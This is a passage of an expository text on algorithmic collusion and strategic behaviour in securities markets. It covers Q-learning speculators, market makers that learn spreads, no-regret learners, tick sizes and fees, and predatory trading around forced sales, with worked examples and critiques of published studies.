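2. As random choices become rarer, both agents place large orders. Prices now move strongly with the news, profits fall, and the entries for large orders sink in every row of the table.
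3. In rows where the previous price moved only moderately, those entries eventually drop below the entries for small orders. Both agents then trade cautiously in these rows. The next price is moderate too, which brings them back to the same rows, and the entries for small orders climb.
4. In rows where the previous price moved strongly, large orders remain the better choice. An unusually strong price movement therefore leads to a spell of aggressive trading.

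The last step works as punishment, although the program has no representation of a rival or of a reason to punish one. Numerical tests suggest that neither agent could gain from a small change in its strategy, so the outcome is approximately a Nash equilibrium. It does not meet the theory's stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires every threatened punishment to be worth carrying out when the time comes.

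### Why noise and efficient prices rule this out

In the earlier example, two traders agreed to buy 30 shares each. A trader who cheats by buying 45 gains $22.50 once and raises the price by $1.50. If noise trading has a standard deviation of one share, it moves the price by about ten cents. Noise alone sets off a trigger placed 30 cents above the expected price about once in 740 rounds, and the trigger catches a cheat every time.

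Now suppose noise has a standard deviation of 60 shares, so that it moves the price by about $6. A trigger set $6 above the expected price goes off in 16% of rounds when both traders cooperate and in 23% when one cheats. Once it goes off, the traders compete forever. Cooperation brings each trader an extra $20 a round, but with so many false alarms and a discount factor of 0.95, it is worth only about $100 in total. Cheating raises the risk of losing that by seven percentage points, an expected cost of about $6.40, which is well below the $22.50 gain. Moving the trigger does not help, because a higher one catches fewer cheats and a lower one ends cooperation sooner.

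The second example uses the numbers of Kyle's market, where less noise would not help the traders. An efficient market maker would respond by raising price impact, and the traders would shrink their orders in proportion. For typical news, cheating in a cartel of two would still move the price by only about a quarter as much as noise does. Price-trigger collusion therefore fails in an efficient market at any level of noise. In the market of Dou and colleagues, investors who ignore news remove this obstacle, because they keep price impact near 1/ξ even when the speculators' orders are much larger than the noise.

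To test the efficient case, the researchers reduced ξ from 500 to 5. The informed traders did not punish a forced deviation at either level of noise, although their profits still exceeded the competitive level. But when ξ is 5, the researchers' pricing formula gives the market maker's estimate of value a weight of only 0.4%. Apart from the scale of the orders, the version with σu = 0.1 is almost the same as the baseline market with σu = 10, so it is mostly another test of noise and only weak evidence about markets with efficient prices.

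### Mistakes that raise profits at high noise

When σu was 100, the agents did not react to price shocks. After one agent was forced to deviate, it went back to its usual order, and its rival did not change its own. The agents still earned more than they would have by competing. Dou and colleagues attribute these profits to a bias against large orders, like that of the earlier trader who gave up on buying 45 shares after one unlucky loss.

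A simplified example shows how a Q-learning agent acquires this bias. The rival always buys 30 shares, each worth $112, and noise traders buy or sell 60 with equal probability. The agent earns $202.50 on average if it buys 45 shares and $180 if it buys 30. Suppose its table already holds these correct averages, its learning rate is 0.1, it ignores future rounds, and it has stopped exploring. It then buys 45 because that choice has the higher value in its table.

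| Noise traders | Profit from buying 45 | New entry for 45 | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 60 | −$67.50 | $175.50 | Buy 30 |
| Sell 60 | $472.50 | $229.50 | Buy 45 |

After the lucky result, the agent keeps buying 45, and later results move the entry for 45 back towards $202.50. After the unlucky result, it switches to buying 30, and the entry for 45 stays at $175.50 because the agent updates only the entry for the action it takes.

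After one loss with 45 shares, the agent may still try 45 again if a bad round with 30 lowers the entry for 30 to $162. If it loses again, the entry for 45 drops to $151.20 and the agent goes back to 30. It always abandons an action when its estimate for that action is low, and the lower the estimate for 45, the worse its luck with 30 must be before it tries 45 again. This affects large orders more because the same noise costs 50% more on 45 shares than on 30. If the rival has made the same mistake, both keep buying 30 and earn the cartel's profit.

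The effect depends on the noise and the learning rate. At the experiments' learning rate of 0.01, the first loss would lower the entry only to $199.80, and the agent would stop choosing 45 only after nine losses in a row. With ten times as much noise, a single loss is again enough. This fits the right-hand side of the U, where collusion increases with noise.

In the March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues attributed the bias mainly to high learning rates, which give recent results too much weight. The July 2025 version, which the *American Economic Review* has invited them to revise and resubmit, puts more emphasis on the unequal treatment of good and bad luck. The example requires both a high learning rate and this unequal treatment. The rule for deciding when the agents have settled may add to the effect, because estimates for small orders fluctuate less and so are more likely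 to keep the same ranking for a million periods.

The theoretical counterpart is an experience-based equilibrium, which is closely related to the self-confirming equilibrium. Dou and colleagues show that one possible form of the bias is equivalent to subtracting from expected profit a penalty proportional to σu² and to the square of the order size. The agents then act like traders who dislike risk, although their only goal is profit. Such an equilibrium exists at every level of noise and for every order size from the cartel's to the competitive one. The theory therefore cannot predict which order size the agents will settle on, and the evidence for this mechanism comes from the simulations.

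One of these varied the discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95. At low noise, agents that put more weight on future profits colluded more, as expected if the prospect of punishment deters them from deviating. At high noise, the discount factor had almost no effect on collusion.

The size of the bias is less certain. At σu = 100, each agent earned about 54 per period. By the model's formulas, competitors would earn about 49, members of a cartel 55, and agents choosing at random from the permitted orders 53. Random choice alone would therefore produce most of the gain over competition. The agents seem to lean towards caution, but the narrow range of permitted orders makes the result look stronger than it is.

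### Who pays for it

At low noise, the two speculators' combined profit of about 108 per period comes almost entirely from the investors who ignore news. At σu = 100, those investors lose about 88 and noise traders lose about 20. The March version's introduction instead named noise traders as the main source of profit in high-noise collusion. At σu = 250, noise traders lose about 125, and the investors who ignore news gain about 16 because they often trade against the noise traders too.

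These are total losses, most of which would also occur under competition. Noise traders' losses depend on price impact, which stays near 0.002 when ξ is 500. The investors who ignore news therefore bear the extra cost of collusion, around 10 per period.

Prices also become less accurate. In the $112 example, the average price falls from $108 when both traders buy 40 shares to $107 when they buy 35 and $106 when they buy 30. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness as the variance of the speculators' combined orders divided by the variance of noise trading. Moving from 40 shares to 35 lowers this ratio by 23%. As the number of speculators rises from two to nine, mispricing moves further from the cartel's level under both mechanisms.

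The study also reports that collusion reduces liquidity, defined as how little a burst of noise trading changes the market maker's inventory. In the baseline market, that inventory is already close to zero and trading costs barely change, so this result deserves less weight than the effect on price accuracy.

### Whether this is collusion

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that "collude" means to agree secretly and suggests wrongdoing, while the abstract of Dou, Goldstein and Ji's paper rules out any agreement, communication or intent.

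Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if together they earn more than in the one-shot Nash equilibrium, and if each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. This definition does not require intent and is separate from the legal one. It includes two traders who both trade too cautiously by mistake. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that Calvano's group might not have called the high-noise result collusion.

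Brown's objection is therefore much stronger at high noise, where neither agent responds to the other, than at low noise. At low noise, each agent's restraint depends on how the other will react to the price, and the punishments serve the same purpose as an agreement.

### Whether better algorithms would compete

Collusion through the price trigger became stronger, and profits rose, when Dou and colleagues gave the agents more to observe, such as past order flow or a longer history of prices. This suggests that the agents don't collude this way only because they are crude. The results also held with a Q-learning market maker, with different starting tables, and across what the researchers consider a reasonable range of learning and exploration rates. In a follow-up on price manipulation by the same three economists, the agents have some ability to plan and again coordinate.

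Ferrara (2025) obtained tacit collusion from gradient ascent, in which an agent repeatedly adjusts its strategy in whatever direction raises its own wealth. This shows that collusion does not require Q-learning. However, the players were a market maker and a trader who accepts its prices, so the result is little evidence about how rival speculators would behave.

Dou and colleagues accept that the high-noise result depends on poor learning. More exploration would not necessarily improve the learning, because at a constant learning rate of 0.01 the latest 69 results for an entry carry half the weight, however often the agent has tried that order. Dou and colleagues reply that practitioners often keep the rate constant, and that the bias comes from favouring the action that looks best, which every reinforcement learner does to some extent.

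A trading firm could find the mistake in other ways. In the simplified example, an analyst who tried each order about 800 times and compared the average profits would probably notice that an order of 45 shares earns more than one of 30. The agents in Gufler and colleagues' experiments also learned badly alongside one another, but their errors lowered their profits. Mistakes help traders as a group only if the traders share them and trade less as a result.

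Identical programs share mistakes more easily, and the main experiments use the same algorithm and settings for both speculators. In the March version, Dou and colleagues call this similarity "instrumental, though not necessary". They also ran sessions in which the agents had different learning rates, and others in which each agent learned which rate to use. When agents learned which rate to use, they often settled on cruder learning, even though either could have gained by switching to a better algorithm if the other didn't switch. Their explanation is that an improvement by one would lead the other to improve too, until neither earned much.

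This is another prisoner's dilemma, with algorithms in place of orders. It's harder to believe that real firms would pass up better algorithms. The agents that choose the learning rates are themselves Q-learners, and may undervalue better algorithms for the same reasons that Q-learners undervalue large orders. Firms employ people to look for an advantage, and a new competitor has no reason to protect the profits of those already in the market.

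### From the simulator to a real market

Hao Yang, who discussed the work of Dou and colleagues at a workshop in January 2025, asked whether anyone trains trading programs for that long and whether market conditions stay the same for long enough. At one trade a second during New York trading hours, 20 million periods would take more than three years, and 50 billion would take about 8,500 years. Yang also doubted that behaviour matching the theory shows the agents have learned its principles.

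Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets, where billions of periods take hours. This makes the training time plausible but raises a problem for the price trigger. In the main experiments, each agent trades with the partner it trained with, so the two have developed their thresholds and punishments together. If two firms trained their agents in separate simulators, one agent might exploit the other's restraint. The learning bias doesn't depend on joint training, because agents that become overcautious in separate noisy simulators will still be overcautious when they trade in the same market.

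Goldstein argues that external validity, whether behaviour in an experiment carries over to the outside world, is less of a worry with algorithms than with people, who may behave differently in a laboratory. Algorithms "do not know the difference", so Goldstein concludes that the results are quite credible as a guide to real markets.

The first part is right for these agents, because a Q-learner that receives two asset values and a price cannot tell a simulated market from a real one. But external validity also depends on whether the experiment resembles the market where people want to apply its results, and algorithms may be worse subjects than people in this respect. In these experiments, changing the amount of noise replaced one mechanism with another, and removing one number from the agents' observations ended the collusion. Dou, Goldstein and Ji are more cautious in the original paper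 than Goldstein is in his later summary. They call the study a proof of concept and leave estimates of the effect on actual markets to future models built from trading data. Such estimates will be hard to check because, as Goldstein notes, researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms.

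## Market makers that learn to set spreads

In Kyle's model, competition forces the market maker to set the price at the asset's expected value and earn nothing. In the main experiments by Dou and colleagues, the market maker also followed a pricing formula, and only the speculators learned. But market-making firms choose their own spreads and want to profit from them. When researchers let learning agents choose the quotes, spreads often settled above the competitive level, even when the agents had no way to threaten one another.

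### The Glosten–Milgrom model

Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of the spread in 1985. Customers arrive one at a time. Some know what the asset is worth, and the rest are noise traders. The market maker cannot tell them apart and has to post its prices before each one arrives, so it sets the ask at the asset's expected value given that the next customer buys, and the bid at the expected value given that the next customer sells.

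Suppose an asset is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 20% of customers are informed. If it is worth 1, every informed customer and half of the noise traders buy, so the next customer buys with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If it is worth 0, only noise traders buy, and the probability of a purchase is 0.4. A purchase raises the probability that the asset is worth 1 from 0.5 to 0.6, so the ask is 0.60. By the same reasoning, a sale lowers the probability to 0.4, so the bid is 0.40.

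As with the earlier share worth $110 or $90, noise traders' losses pay for informed traders' gains, and the market maker breaks even despite charging a spread of 0.20. The spread in this example always equals the fraction of customers who are informed, so it would be 0.50 if half of them were informed.

Each trade also moves the quotes. After one purchase, the market maker starts from a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the same calculation gives an ask of about 0.69 and a bid of 0.50. Over many customers, more orders arrive on the side that the informed traders take, so the quotes approach the true value.

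### Why competition should remove the profit

Suppose two market makers both ask 0.70. Half of all customers buy, each sale earns 0.10 on average, and the two firms split the sales equally, so each earns 0.025 per customer. A firm that asks 0.69 wins every buyer and earns 0.045. Its rival then does best to ask 0.68, and so on. With a tick (the smallest permitted price step) of 0.01, the undercutting stops at about 0.62, where cutting the price by another tick to win every buyer earns a firm no more than sharing them. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Two firms are enough for it, and adding a third makes almost no difference.

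The argument assumes each firm knows that 0.69 will earn more than 0.70, but a learning agent has to find this out from its own trades.

### Why Q-learners stop undercutting

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) had two Q-learning programs play a version of this game in which clients only buy. A share is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. Each client values it at its true worth plus an amount reflecting private needs, which is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 5. The client buys if the lower of the two asks is below that valuation. Clients are therefore more likely to buy when the share is worth 4, which exposes the programs to adverse selection.

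Each program chooses among 139 prices from 1.1 to 14.9. The researchers did 1,000 runs of a million clients each. Random exploration becomes less frequent over time and amounts to about 12,500 choices per run, or 90 for each price.

The competitive price in this market is 2.68, and rational market makers limited to the same prices would ask at most 2.80. The programs' final price averaged 4.97. In every run, both programs settled on the same price as each other, and it was above the competitive one.

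At a price of 5, each program earns an average of 0.30 per client, but one that asked 4.90 would earn 0.59. This advantage is hard to detect because profits vary widely between clients. By the model's formulas, about 70% of clients would not buy at 4.90, 21% would buy a share worth 4, for a profit of 0.90, and 8% would buy a worthless share, for a profit of 4.90. Two-thirds of the expected profit comes from that 8%. Even if the rival's price never changed, a program would need to try each price about 107 times before the expected difference between their averages was twice its standard error. Random exploration provides only about 90 tries, and the rival's price does change. An unlucky series leaves the entry for 4.90 too low, much as it did for the speculators' large orders.

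Prices fall at first. When both programs charge a lot, undercutting brings a large gain, and the programs learn to do it within roughly the first 20,000 clients. As prices fall, the gain from undercutting shrinks faster than the noise, and the programs have little exploration left.

Colliard and colleagues fixed one program's price at 5.0 to measure how much it matters that a rival's price changes. The other program learned to undercut, and its most common final price was 4.9, but its average preferred price fell to 4.9 only after about 46,000 clients.

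The programs handled adverse selection surprisingly well with no built-in knowledge of it, making a profit on average in every setting the researchers tried. They quoted higher ask prices when purchases carried information about the share's value than in a comparison market where clients bought equally often at any given price but their purchases revealed nothing. They kept more profit per sale in the comparison market. They also widened their spreads when clients' private needs varied more, although the competitive spread narrows in that case because purchases reveal less.

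Colliard and colleagues attribute both results to noisier profits. Without adverse selection, a buyer is as likely to take a worthless share as a valuable one, so the profit from asking 4.90 against a rival at 5 has a variance of 2.93 instead of 1.81. This explanation is only a rule of thumb, and the researchers acknowledge that undercutting is also more profitable without adverse selection, which should make it easier to learn. At a price of 5, the gain from undercutting is about 45% larger and the standard deviation of profit only about 30% larger, so it is not obvious why the extra noise should outweigh the extra gain.

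### Punishment and failure to undercut

These programs keep no record of earlier quotes, so neither can punish the other for undercutting. The low-noise speculators of Dou and colleagues did have such a record, and their collusion disappeared when the researchers removed it. More exploration is the remedy for Colliard's programs, whose prices became much more competitive when the exploration rate never fell below a minimum.

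A program that is undercut earns nothing, so its estimate of the profit from its usual price falls, and it eventually tries another price. Colliard and colleagues calculate that a rational dealer facing such a program would not keep undercutting it, because both would end up with no profit. The dealer would do better to keep the price high and take most of the business. Slow adjustment can therefore deter a well-informed rival from undercutting, much as a threat would.

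The researchers also let dealers choose their programs' learning and exploration rates. In up to 1,000 trial runs of each alternative, no change from the baseline raised a dealer's profit by a statistically significant amount. A program that undercuts sooner gains for a while, but then its rival lowers its price too.

Han (2021, *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers*) also studied Q-learners without memory, and called high spreads among them "cooperation" because they cannot punish undercutting. In one example, two market makers choose between spreads of 0.41 and 0.80 and share each order if they choose the same one. Sharing at 0.80 earns each of them 0.40, while undercutting earns 0.41. Eight of ten runs ended at the lower spread when the initial Q-values favored neither, but eight of ten ended at 0.80 when the initial values slightly favored it. The initial values largely determined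 the outcome because undercutting gained so little.

Han then gave the programs a memory of the last quotes, in a market with four possible spreads on each side. Programs that ignored the future still chose the lowest spread. Programs with a discount factor of 0.9 earned 0.112 per period with memory and 0.093 without it. Punishment could explain the higher earnings, but testing whether the programs had learned to punish would require forcing one to deviate, as Dou and colleagues did.

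Market makers also learn to charge a markup when a neural network replaces Q-learning's table. Cont and Xiong (2023) found this using deep reinforcement learning in *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets*. In their model, customers ask several dealers for quotes, and each dealer sets its bid and ask according to the shares it already holds. The dealers share no information, and their quotes do not depend directly on rivals' earlier quotes, but their spreads still ended above those of the Nash equilibrium. No customer is informed, so the extra spread cannot be compensation for adverse selection.

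All of these experiments train the competing programs together. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes simulations with simpler trial-and-error methods, in which high prices seemed to arise only when the agents used the same algorithm and started learning at the same time. The researchers concluded that such an outcome is very unlikely in financial markets. That seems too strong, because firms can buy similar software and retrain it on similar schedules, but the result is a good reason not to treat the size of a simulated markup as a forecast.

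### Traces in the quotes

Colliard and colleagues looked for patterns that would distinguish their programs from rational market makers in trading data.

| What changes | Competitive market makers | Trained Q-learners |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse selection increases | Spread widens | Spread widens within a few hundred clients |
| Adverse selection decreases | Spread narrows | Spread stays the same |
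| A client buys, and another arrives before the value is known | Ask rises from 2.8 to 3.4 | Ask rises from 4.8 to 5.8 |
| The first client does not buy | Ask falls | Ask barely moves |
| More market makers enter | Spread stays the same | Spread narrows gradually |

The program responds unevenly to adverse selection because of how its table changes. When adverse selection increases, the usual price earns less, and its entry falls below the entry for a higher price. When adverse selection decreases, the usual price earns more, so its entry rises and the program is even less likely to switch to another price. Economists have found the same pattern, known as "rockets and feathers", in product markets, where prices rise quickly when costs go up and fall slowly when costs come down.

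The programs overreact to a purchase because they get little practice at setting prices after one. At the prices they charge, only about 30% of first clients buy. They also treat the period after a purchase as three separate situations, depending on whether they made the sale, shared it or missed it. Each situation therefore gets fewer updates, and the programs learn less about undercutting in it. Colliard and colleagues suggest that the same weakness might contribute to sudden losses of liquidity after rare events.

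None of these signs alone would identify a learning agent. If quotes jump too far after a trade, part of the move later reverses, but economists have long attributed such reversals to the costs of processing orders and holding inventory. The gradual effect of entry is more unusual. Colliard and colleagues point to Canadian data in which spreads narrowed step by step as high-frequency market makers entered, which is hard to explain if two competitors are enough to make spreads competitive. But those data do not show whether the firms used learning agents.

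### Whether more market makers help

Programs in Colliard's market learn to undercut more easily when they have more competitors. If ten programs share the business equally, one that undercuts the rest gains the other nine-tenths, compared with half if there are only two programs. The profit from not undercutting also varies less when there are more programs.

Han reaches the gloomier conclusion that adding market makers may not lead learning programs to choose the lowest spread. Han's programs always choose partly at random, and a setting called the temperature determines how often they pick spreads with lower estimated profits. As the number of market makers grows, each one's share of an order shrinks towards zero, and so does the difference in profit between one spread and another. Han proves that if the temperature does not fall quickly enough as market makers enter, each program ends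 up choosing all the available spreads equally often. The programs all choose the lowest spread only if the temperature falls faster than 1/N, where N is the number of market makers.

Han infers that adding market makers is not an effective way to prevent cooperation. Adding them could still help customers, because customers trade at the best quote, not the average one. If 50 market makers each choose at random among ten spreads, at least one offers the lowest spread 99.5% of the time. The theorem describes programs that have become nearly indifferent about what to quote, which would cost their owners more money than it would cost their customers.

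### Learners with no swap regret

If poor learning causes the markup, a better learning rule might remove it. Computer scientists often judge such rules by regret, or how much more a program would have earned by choosing differently. Internal regret measures the gain from replacing one price with another, such as asking 4.90 whenever the program asked 5.00, if the rival's quotes had stayed the same. A program has no internal regret if this gain, averaged over all rounds, shrinks to zero for every pair of prices. Swap regret measures the gain from replacing all the prices at once, each with its own best substitute. When the number of prices is finite, a program with no internal regret also has no swap regret, and vice versa.

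Two programs that both ask 5.00 forever in Colliard's market do not meet this standard, because each could have earned 0.29 more per client. Collusion sustained by threats doesn't meet it either, because the regret calculation holds the rival's quotes fixed. This leaves out any later punishment, so the short-run gain from undercutting counts as regret in every round. Two programs without swap regret therefore cannot settle on a price that either could profitably undercut.

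High spreads can persist even when no firm would regret its quote. In another of Han's examples, the only possible spreads are 0.10 and 0.80. Sharing orders at 0.80 earns each firm 0.40, while undercutting earns only 0.10, so neither firm would regret staying at 0.80. Programs might also keep changing their prices in a coordinated pattern. Such a pattern is a correlated equilibrium if no player, knowing its own quote and how the quotes are correlated, would gain by changing it. The average play of programs without internal regret approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which in some games includes outcomes that are bad for customers.

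Onger and Foscari (2026) show in *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* that nothing of the kind remains in their model when the tick is small. Market makers post a bid and an ask, and a trader who knows the asset's value must trade, buying if the value is above the midpoint of the best quotes and selling if it is below. Unlike in the Glosten–Milgrom model, there are no noise traders, and the quotes affect only the direction of the trade.

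In equilibrium, market makers break even on average on both sales and purchases. Suppose the asset's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and traders buy when it is above the midpoint of the bid and ask and sell when it is below. With a midpoint of 0.50, the value averages 0.75 when traders buy and 0.25 when they sell, so the ask is 0.75 and the bid is 0.25. A firm that cut its ask to 0.70 would win every buyer but lower the midpoint to 0.475. The asset would then be worth 0.7375 on average when someone buys, so the firm would lose 0.0375 per sale.

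Onger and Foscari prove that an equilibrium of this kind always exists. Their theorem about learning also requires that every value in the range is possible and that the break-even quotes do not change too quickly as the midpoint moves. Under those conditions, the best bid and ask in every correlated equilibrium approach the break-even range as the tick shrinks to zero. They prove this by considering the most extreme quotes that could occur. If the highest best ask were more than a few ticks above the break-even level, some firm would gain by undercutting it. If the lowest were more than a tick below that level, the firm quoting it would gain by raising it. Two programs without internal regret will therefore quote close to competitive prices on average over time.

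The simulations fit the theorem only roughly. With prices limited to multiples of 0.1, the learned spread grew with the asset's volatility, as the theory predicts, but stayed above the theoretical spread even after 1.5 million rounds. Smaller ticks moved the quotes towards the competitive range, though not steadily. They also make the learning problem much larger, since a tick of 0.1 allows 66 combinations of bid and ask and a tick of 0.01 allows 5,151. The guarantee also covers only markets where both firms use such programs, not those where one firm knows its rival's learning rule and plans around it.

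In this model, the competitive spread doubles when volatility doubles, and every market maker widens its quotes at the same time. A test that takes simultaneous widening as a sign of collusion would flag this market unless it controlled for volatility.

### When both sides of the trade gain from a high price

Undercutting works because one market maker can take business from another. In *The Invisible Handshake*, Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2025) study a much weaker conflict of interest, between a market maker and the trader on the other side. As mentioned earlier, gradient ascent led to tacit collusion in this market. The trader chooses how much to buy or sell, and the market maker chooses how strongly the price responds. Competition has already removed the market maker's expected profit on each trade, but both players still hold shares and measure their wealth at the current price.

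Suppose the market maker has 60 shares and the trader has 40. If a purchase pushes the price up by $1, the market maker gains $60 on paper and the trader gains $40. Neither gains from pushing it back down. Foscari and colleagues divide each player's reward into a competitive part, which favours no price impact, and a shared part, which favours a rising price whenever the two together own shares. They prove that the two learning agents reach strategies that keep pushing the price above its fundamental value. In their simulations, eventually only purchases move the price. In a prediction market, every winning position has a matching losing one, so total holdings are zero and both the shared part and the mispricing disappear.

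So a narrow spread would not protect investors from this outcome. But the model has no outsider who could profit by shorting an overpriced asset, and neither player ever has to turn its paper wealth into cash. The authors present the model as a proof of concept and do not expect actual prices to rise without limit.

### Ticks, fees and the routing of orders

Human market makers have kept spreads wide too. In the early 1990s, American stocks usually traded in steps of an eighth of a dollar. According to Han, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found in 1994 that Nasdaq market makers avoided odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜, in 70 of 100 actively traded stocks. If every bid and ask is an even eighth, the spread is at least 25 cents. Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994, and several dealers suddenly began using more odd eighths on 27 May.

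Investors sued, and in December 1997 brokerage firms agreed to pay about $900 million without admitting wrongdoing. The US market regulator also introduced new rules for handling customers' orders that year. The *Los Angeles Times* had reported that dealers harassed colleagues who broke the usual spreads, so punishment seems to have helped maintain the convention. A coarse tick also made the convention easy to follow, and a single odd-eighth quote showed that someone had broken it.

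A large tick can keep spreads wide even without a convention, because a market maker has to give up more profit per trade to undercut. In the example with an ask of 0.60, a tick of 0.05 would let two market makers stay at 0.70, since each earns 0.025 per customer by sharing and would earn the same by asking 0.65. Han's market, where the only spreads are 0.10 and 0.80, is an extreme case. If the firms could also choose 0.70, undercutting would earn 0.70 instead of the 0.40 from sharing, and the high spread would no longer be an equilibrium.

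In *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022) prove that many learning algorithms end up at a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game in simple symmetric games. In market making, they find that a large tick obstructs competition, while a smaller one lowers customers' costs but slows learning.

Colliard and colleagues found that slow learning can reverse the benefit of a smaller tick. When they cut the tick from 1 to 0.1, the average spread widened, and it narrowed only slightly at still smaller ticks. With a tick of 1, each program had 13 prices to choose from and tried each about 960 times at random, but with a tick of 0.01 it had 1,399 prices and tried each about nine times. When the researchers increased exploration to keep the number of tries per price constant, smaller ticks did narrow the spread. An exchange that cuts its tick may therefore not get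 the full benefit until firms retrain their programs.

Evidence from exchanges is more encouraging. Foley, Meling and Ødegaard (2022), in *Tick Size Wars*, studied a period when European exchanges competed by cutting their tick sizes. Exchanges that made cuts took business immediately from those that did not, trading costs fell, and the volume on offer rose. The data cover whole markets, with people and programs mixed together, so they do not establish how learning agents respond.

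Fees are a less direct tool. Many exchanges pay a rebate to the market maker in each trade and charge a fee to the customer. When market makers compete and the tick is fine, this changes little. With a rebate and a fee of 0.02 each, the ask falls from 0.60 to 0.58 and the buyer still pays 0.60 in total. A rebate can matter when the market is stuck at a wide spread, because it rewards a firm for winning the whole order. In Han's market with spreads of 0.10 and 0.80, undercutting becomes profitable once the rebate exceeds 0.60. But if customers fund the rebate, they pay more than 0.70 in total and save less than 0.10. In simulations for a later paper on such fees, Han found that a larger rebate does not always lower customers' total cost.

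An exchange or other trading venue can also reward tight quotes with more orders. In *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten learning dealers. Normally the venue divides orders equally, whatever the dealers quote. Before some periods, it announces that part of the orders will go to the tightest quotes. A dealer who then undercuts the other nine by three ticks gets about half the orders instead of a tenth.

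A wide spread may be fair compensation for risk, so Wu and colleagues used recent price movements to identify calm periods, when risk explains less of the spread, and concentrated the intervention in those periods. They retrained 20 separate groups of dealers under this rule and under a rule that applied the same interventions at random times. Targeting calm periods lowered customers' costs in those periods in all 20 groups, by an average of 0.04 ticks.

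The gain is small, given that quotes can range from one to seven ticks, and customers paid more in risky periods. The rule is worthwhile only if a venue weights costs in calm periods at least 1.38 times as heavily as costs in risky ones. The baseline market gives dealers no reward for a tighter quote, so the experiment is better evidence about when to intervene than about how much a venue with ordinary price competition would gain.

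## Selling a large position while others watch

A fund that must sell a large position by a deadline can choose only how to spread the sale over time, whereas a market maker can withdraw its quotes and an informed trader can wait for a better opportunity.

### One seller, unobserved

The standard solution for a seller without rivals comes from Almgren and Chriss (2001), in *Optimal execution of portfolio transactions*. They split price impact into two parts. Permanent impact lowers the price of every later trade, by γ for each share sold. Temporary impact depends on speed and then disappears: a seller who sells v shares in a period receives ηv less for each of them. The cost C of the sale is the position's value at the starting price minus the cash it brings in. The seller minimises

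E[C] + a·Var[C]

where a measures aversion to risk. Selling quickly raises the expected cost through temporary impact. Selling slowly raises the variance, because the price can move for unrelated reasons while the seller still holds shares.

Permanent impact costs about γX²/2 on a position of X shares whatever the schedule, so it drops out of the decision. Temporary impact does not. If η is $0.002, selling 100 shares in one period costs $20, while selling ten in each of ten periods costs $2. A seller who ignores risk (a = 0) therefore sells at an even pace. A risk-averse seller starts faster and slows down, and at time t still holds

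x(t) = X · sinh(k(T − t)) / sinh(kT), with k = √(aσ²/η)

Here T is the deadline, σ is the price's volatility, and sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which is nearly linear close to zero and grows exponentially for larger values. Halfway to the deadline, the seller has 32% of the position left when kT is 2 and only 8% when kT is 5, compared with 50% when selling at an even pace.

The whole schedule follows from numbers known at the start. A rival who works them out can therefore predict the sales.

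### A rival who knows about the sale

Suppose the price starts at $10, falls by $1 for each share sold and rises by $1 for each share bought, and each trade executes at the average of the prices before and after it. A fund has to sell one share in each of two periods. If no one else trades, it receives $9.50 and $8.50, or $18 in total. Now suppose a rival also sells one share in period 1 and buys it back in period 3.

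| Period | Trades | Price before and after | Execution price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fund sells 1, rival sells 1 | $10 to $8 | $9.00 |
| 2 | Fund sells 1 | $8 to $7 | $7.50 |
| 3 | Rival buys 1 | $7 to $8 | $7.50 |

The fund receives $16.50 instead of $18, and the rival gains the $1.50 difference. Other investors buy three shares for $25.50 and sell one back for $7.50, so they still pay a net $18 for two shares.

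The rival's own sale and purchase move the price by equal amounts in opposite directions, so its profit comes from the fund's price impact. Each additional share the rival sold in period 1 and bought back in period 3 would earn it another $1.50, so a realistic model has to limit how much it can trade.

*Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models large traders whose positions are capped. In the paper, trading is predatory if it exploits or creates another investor's need to sell. In one example, two traders hold eight shares each, the cap is ten shares per trader, and the price is $116. One trader has to sell everything. The other trader sells its eight shares at the same time, which drives the price down to $100, and then buys ten, which brings it back to $110. The forced seller receives an average of $108 a share. It would have received $112 if the other trader had waited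 until the sale was over.

Competition between predators reduces the damage. A predator who waits for the lowest price risks letting the others buy first, so several predators start buying before the forced sale ends. Brunnermeier and Pedersen vary the number of traders while keeping their combined holdings and capacity fixed. By their formulas, the price falls $3.33 below its final level with two predators, $0.83 with six and $0.26 with eighteen.

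If predators colluded, they could all wait to buy, as a single predator does. The traders in this model cannot see one another's trades, so they cannot punish anyone who buys early. But in Dou and colleagues' study, speculators in low-noise markets learned to punish using only prices, so predators that learn might do the same.

In the model, when rivals have enough spare capacity, they compete to buy from the start instead of preying on a known seller, and the price never overshoots. *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades* (Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues, 2015) examines funds that hold crude oil futures and regularly replace expiring contracts with later ones. It finds that, on balance, strategic traders supply liquidity to these predictable trades when the market is resilient, meaning that prices recover quickly from large orders. The replacement trades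 still cost an average of 3% a year.

### Why rivals hold back

The fund in the $10 example could protect itself by selling both shares in period 1. It would then receive $17 instead of $16.50, and the rival would earn only $1. If the fund were alone, selling quickly would cost it nothing, because the example has no temporary impact.

*Episodic Liquidity Crises* (Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan, 2007) includes temporary price impact, which makes it expensive to race to sell. The seller and the predator both sell rapidly at first, and the predator later buys back. The predator gains between half and four-fifths of what the seller loses, and the rest goes to the investors on the other side of the hurried trades.

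Two dealers who expect to meet again can both gain by agreeing not to prey on each other, because either may be the next forced seller. Carlin and colleagues consider a trigger strategy in which one act of preying ends the agreement for good. If temporary impact is small, the predator gains about half of what the seller loses. In that case, if each dealer has a 50% chance of distress in every round, the agreement holds as long as a dollar next round is worth at least 57 cents today. With a 10% chance, the dollar must be worth at least 90 cents, because each dealer expects to wait longer before needing the other's restraint.

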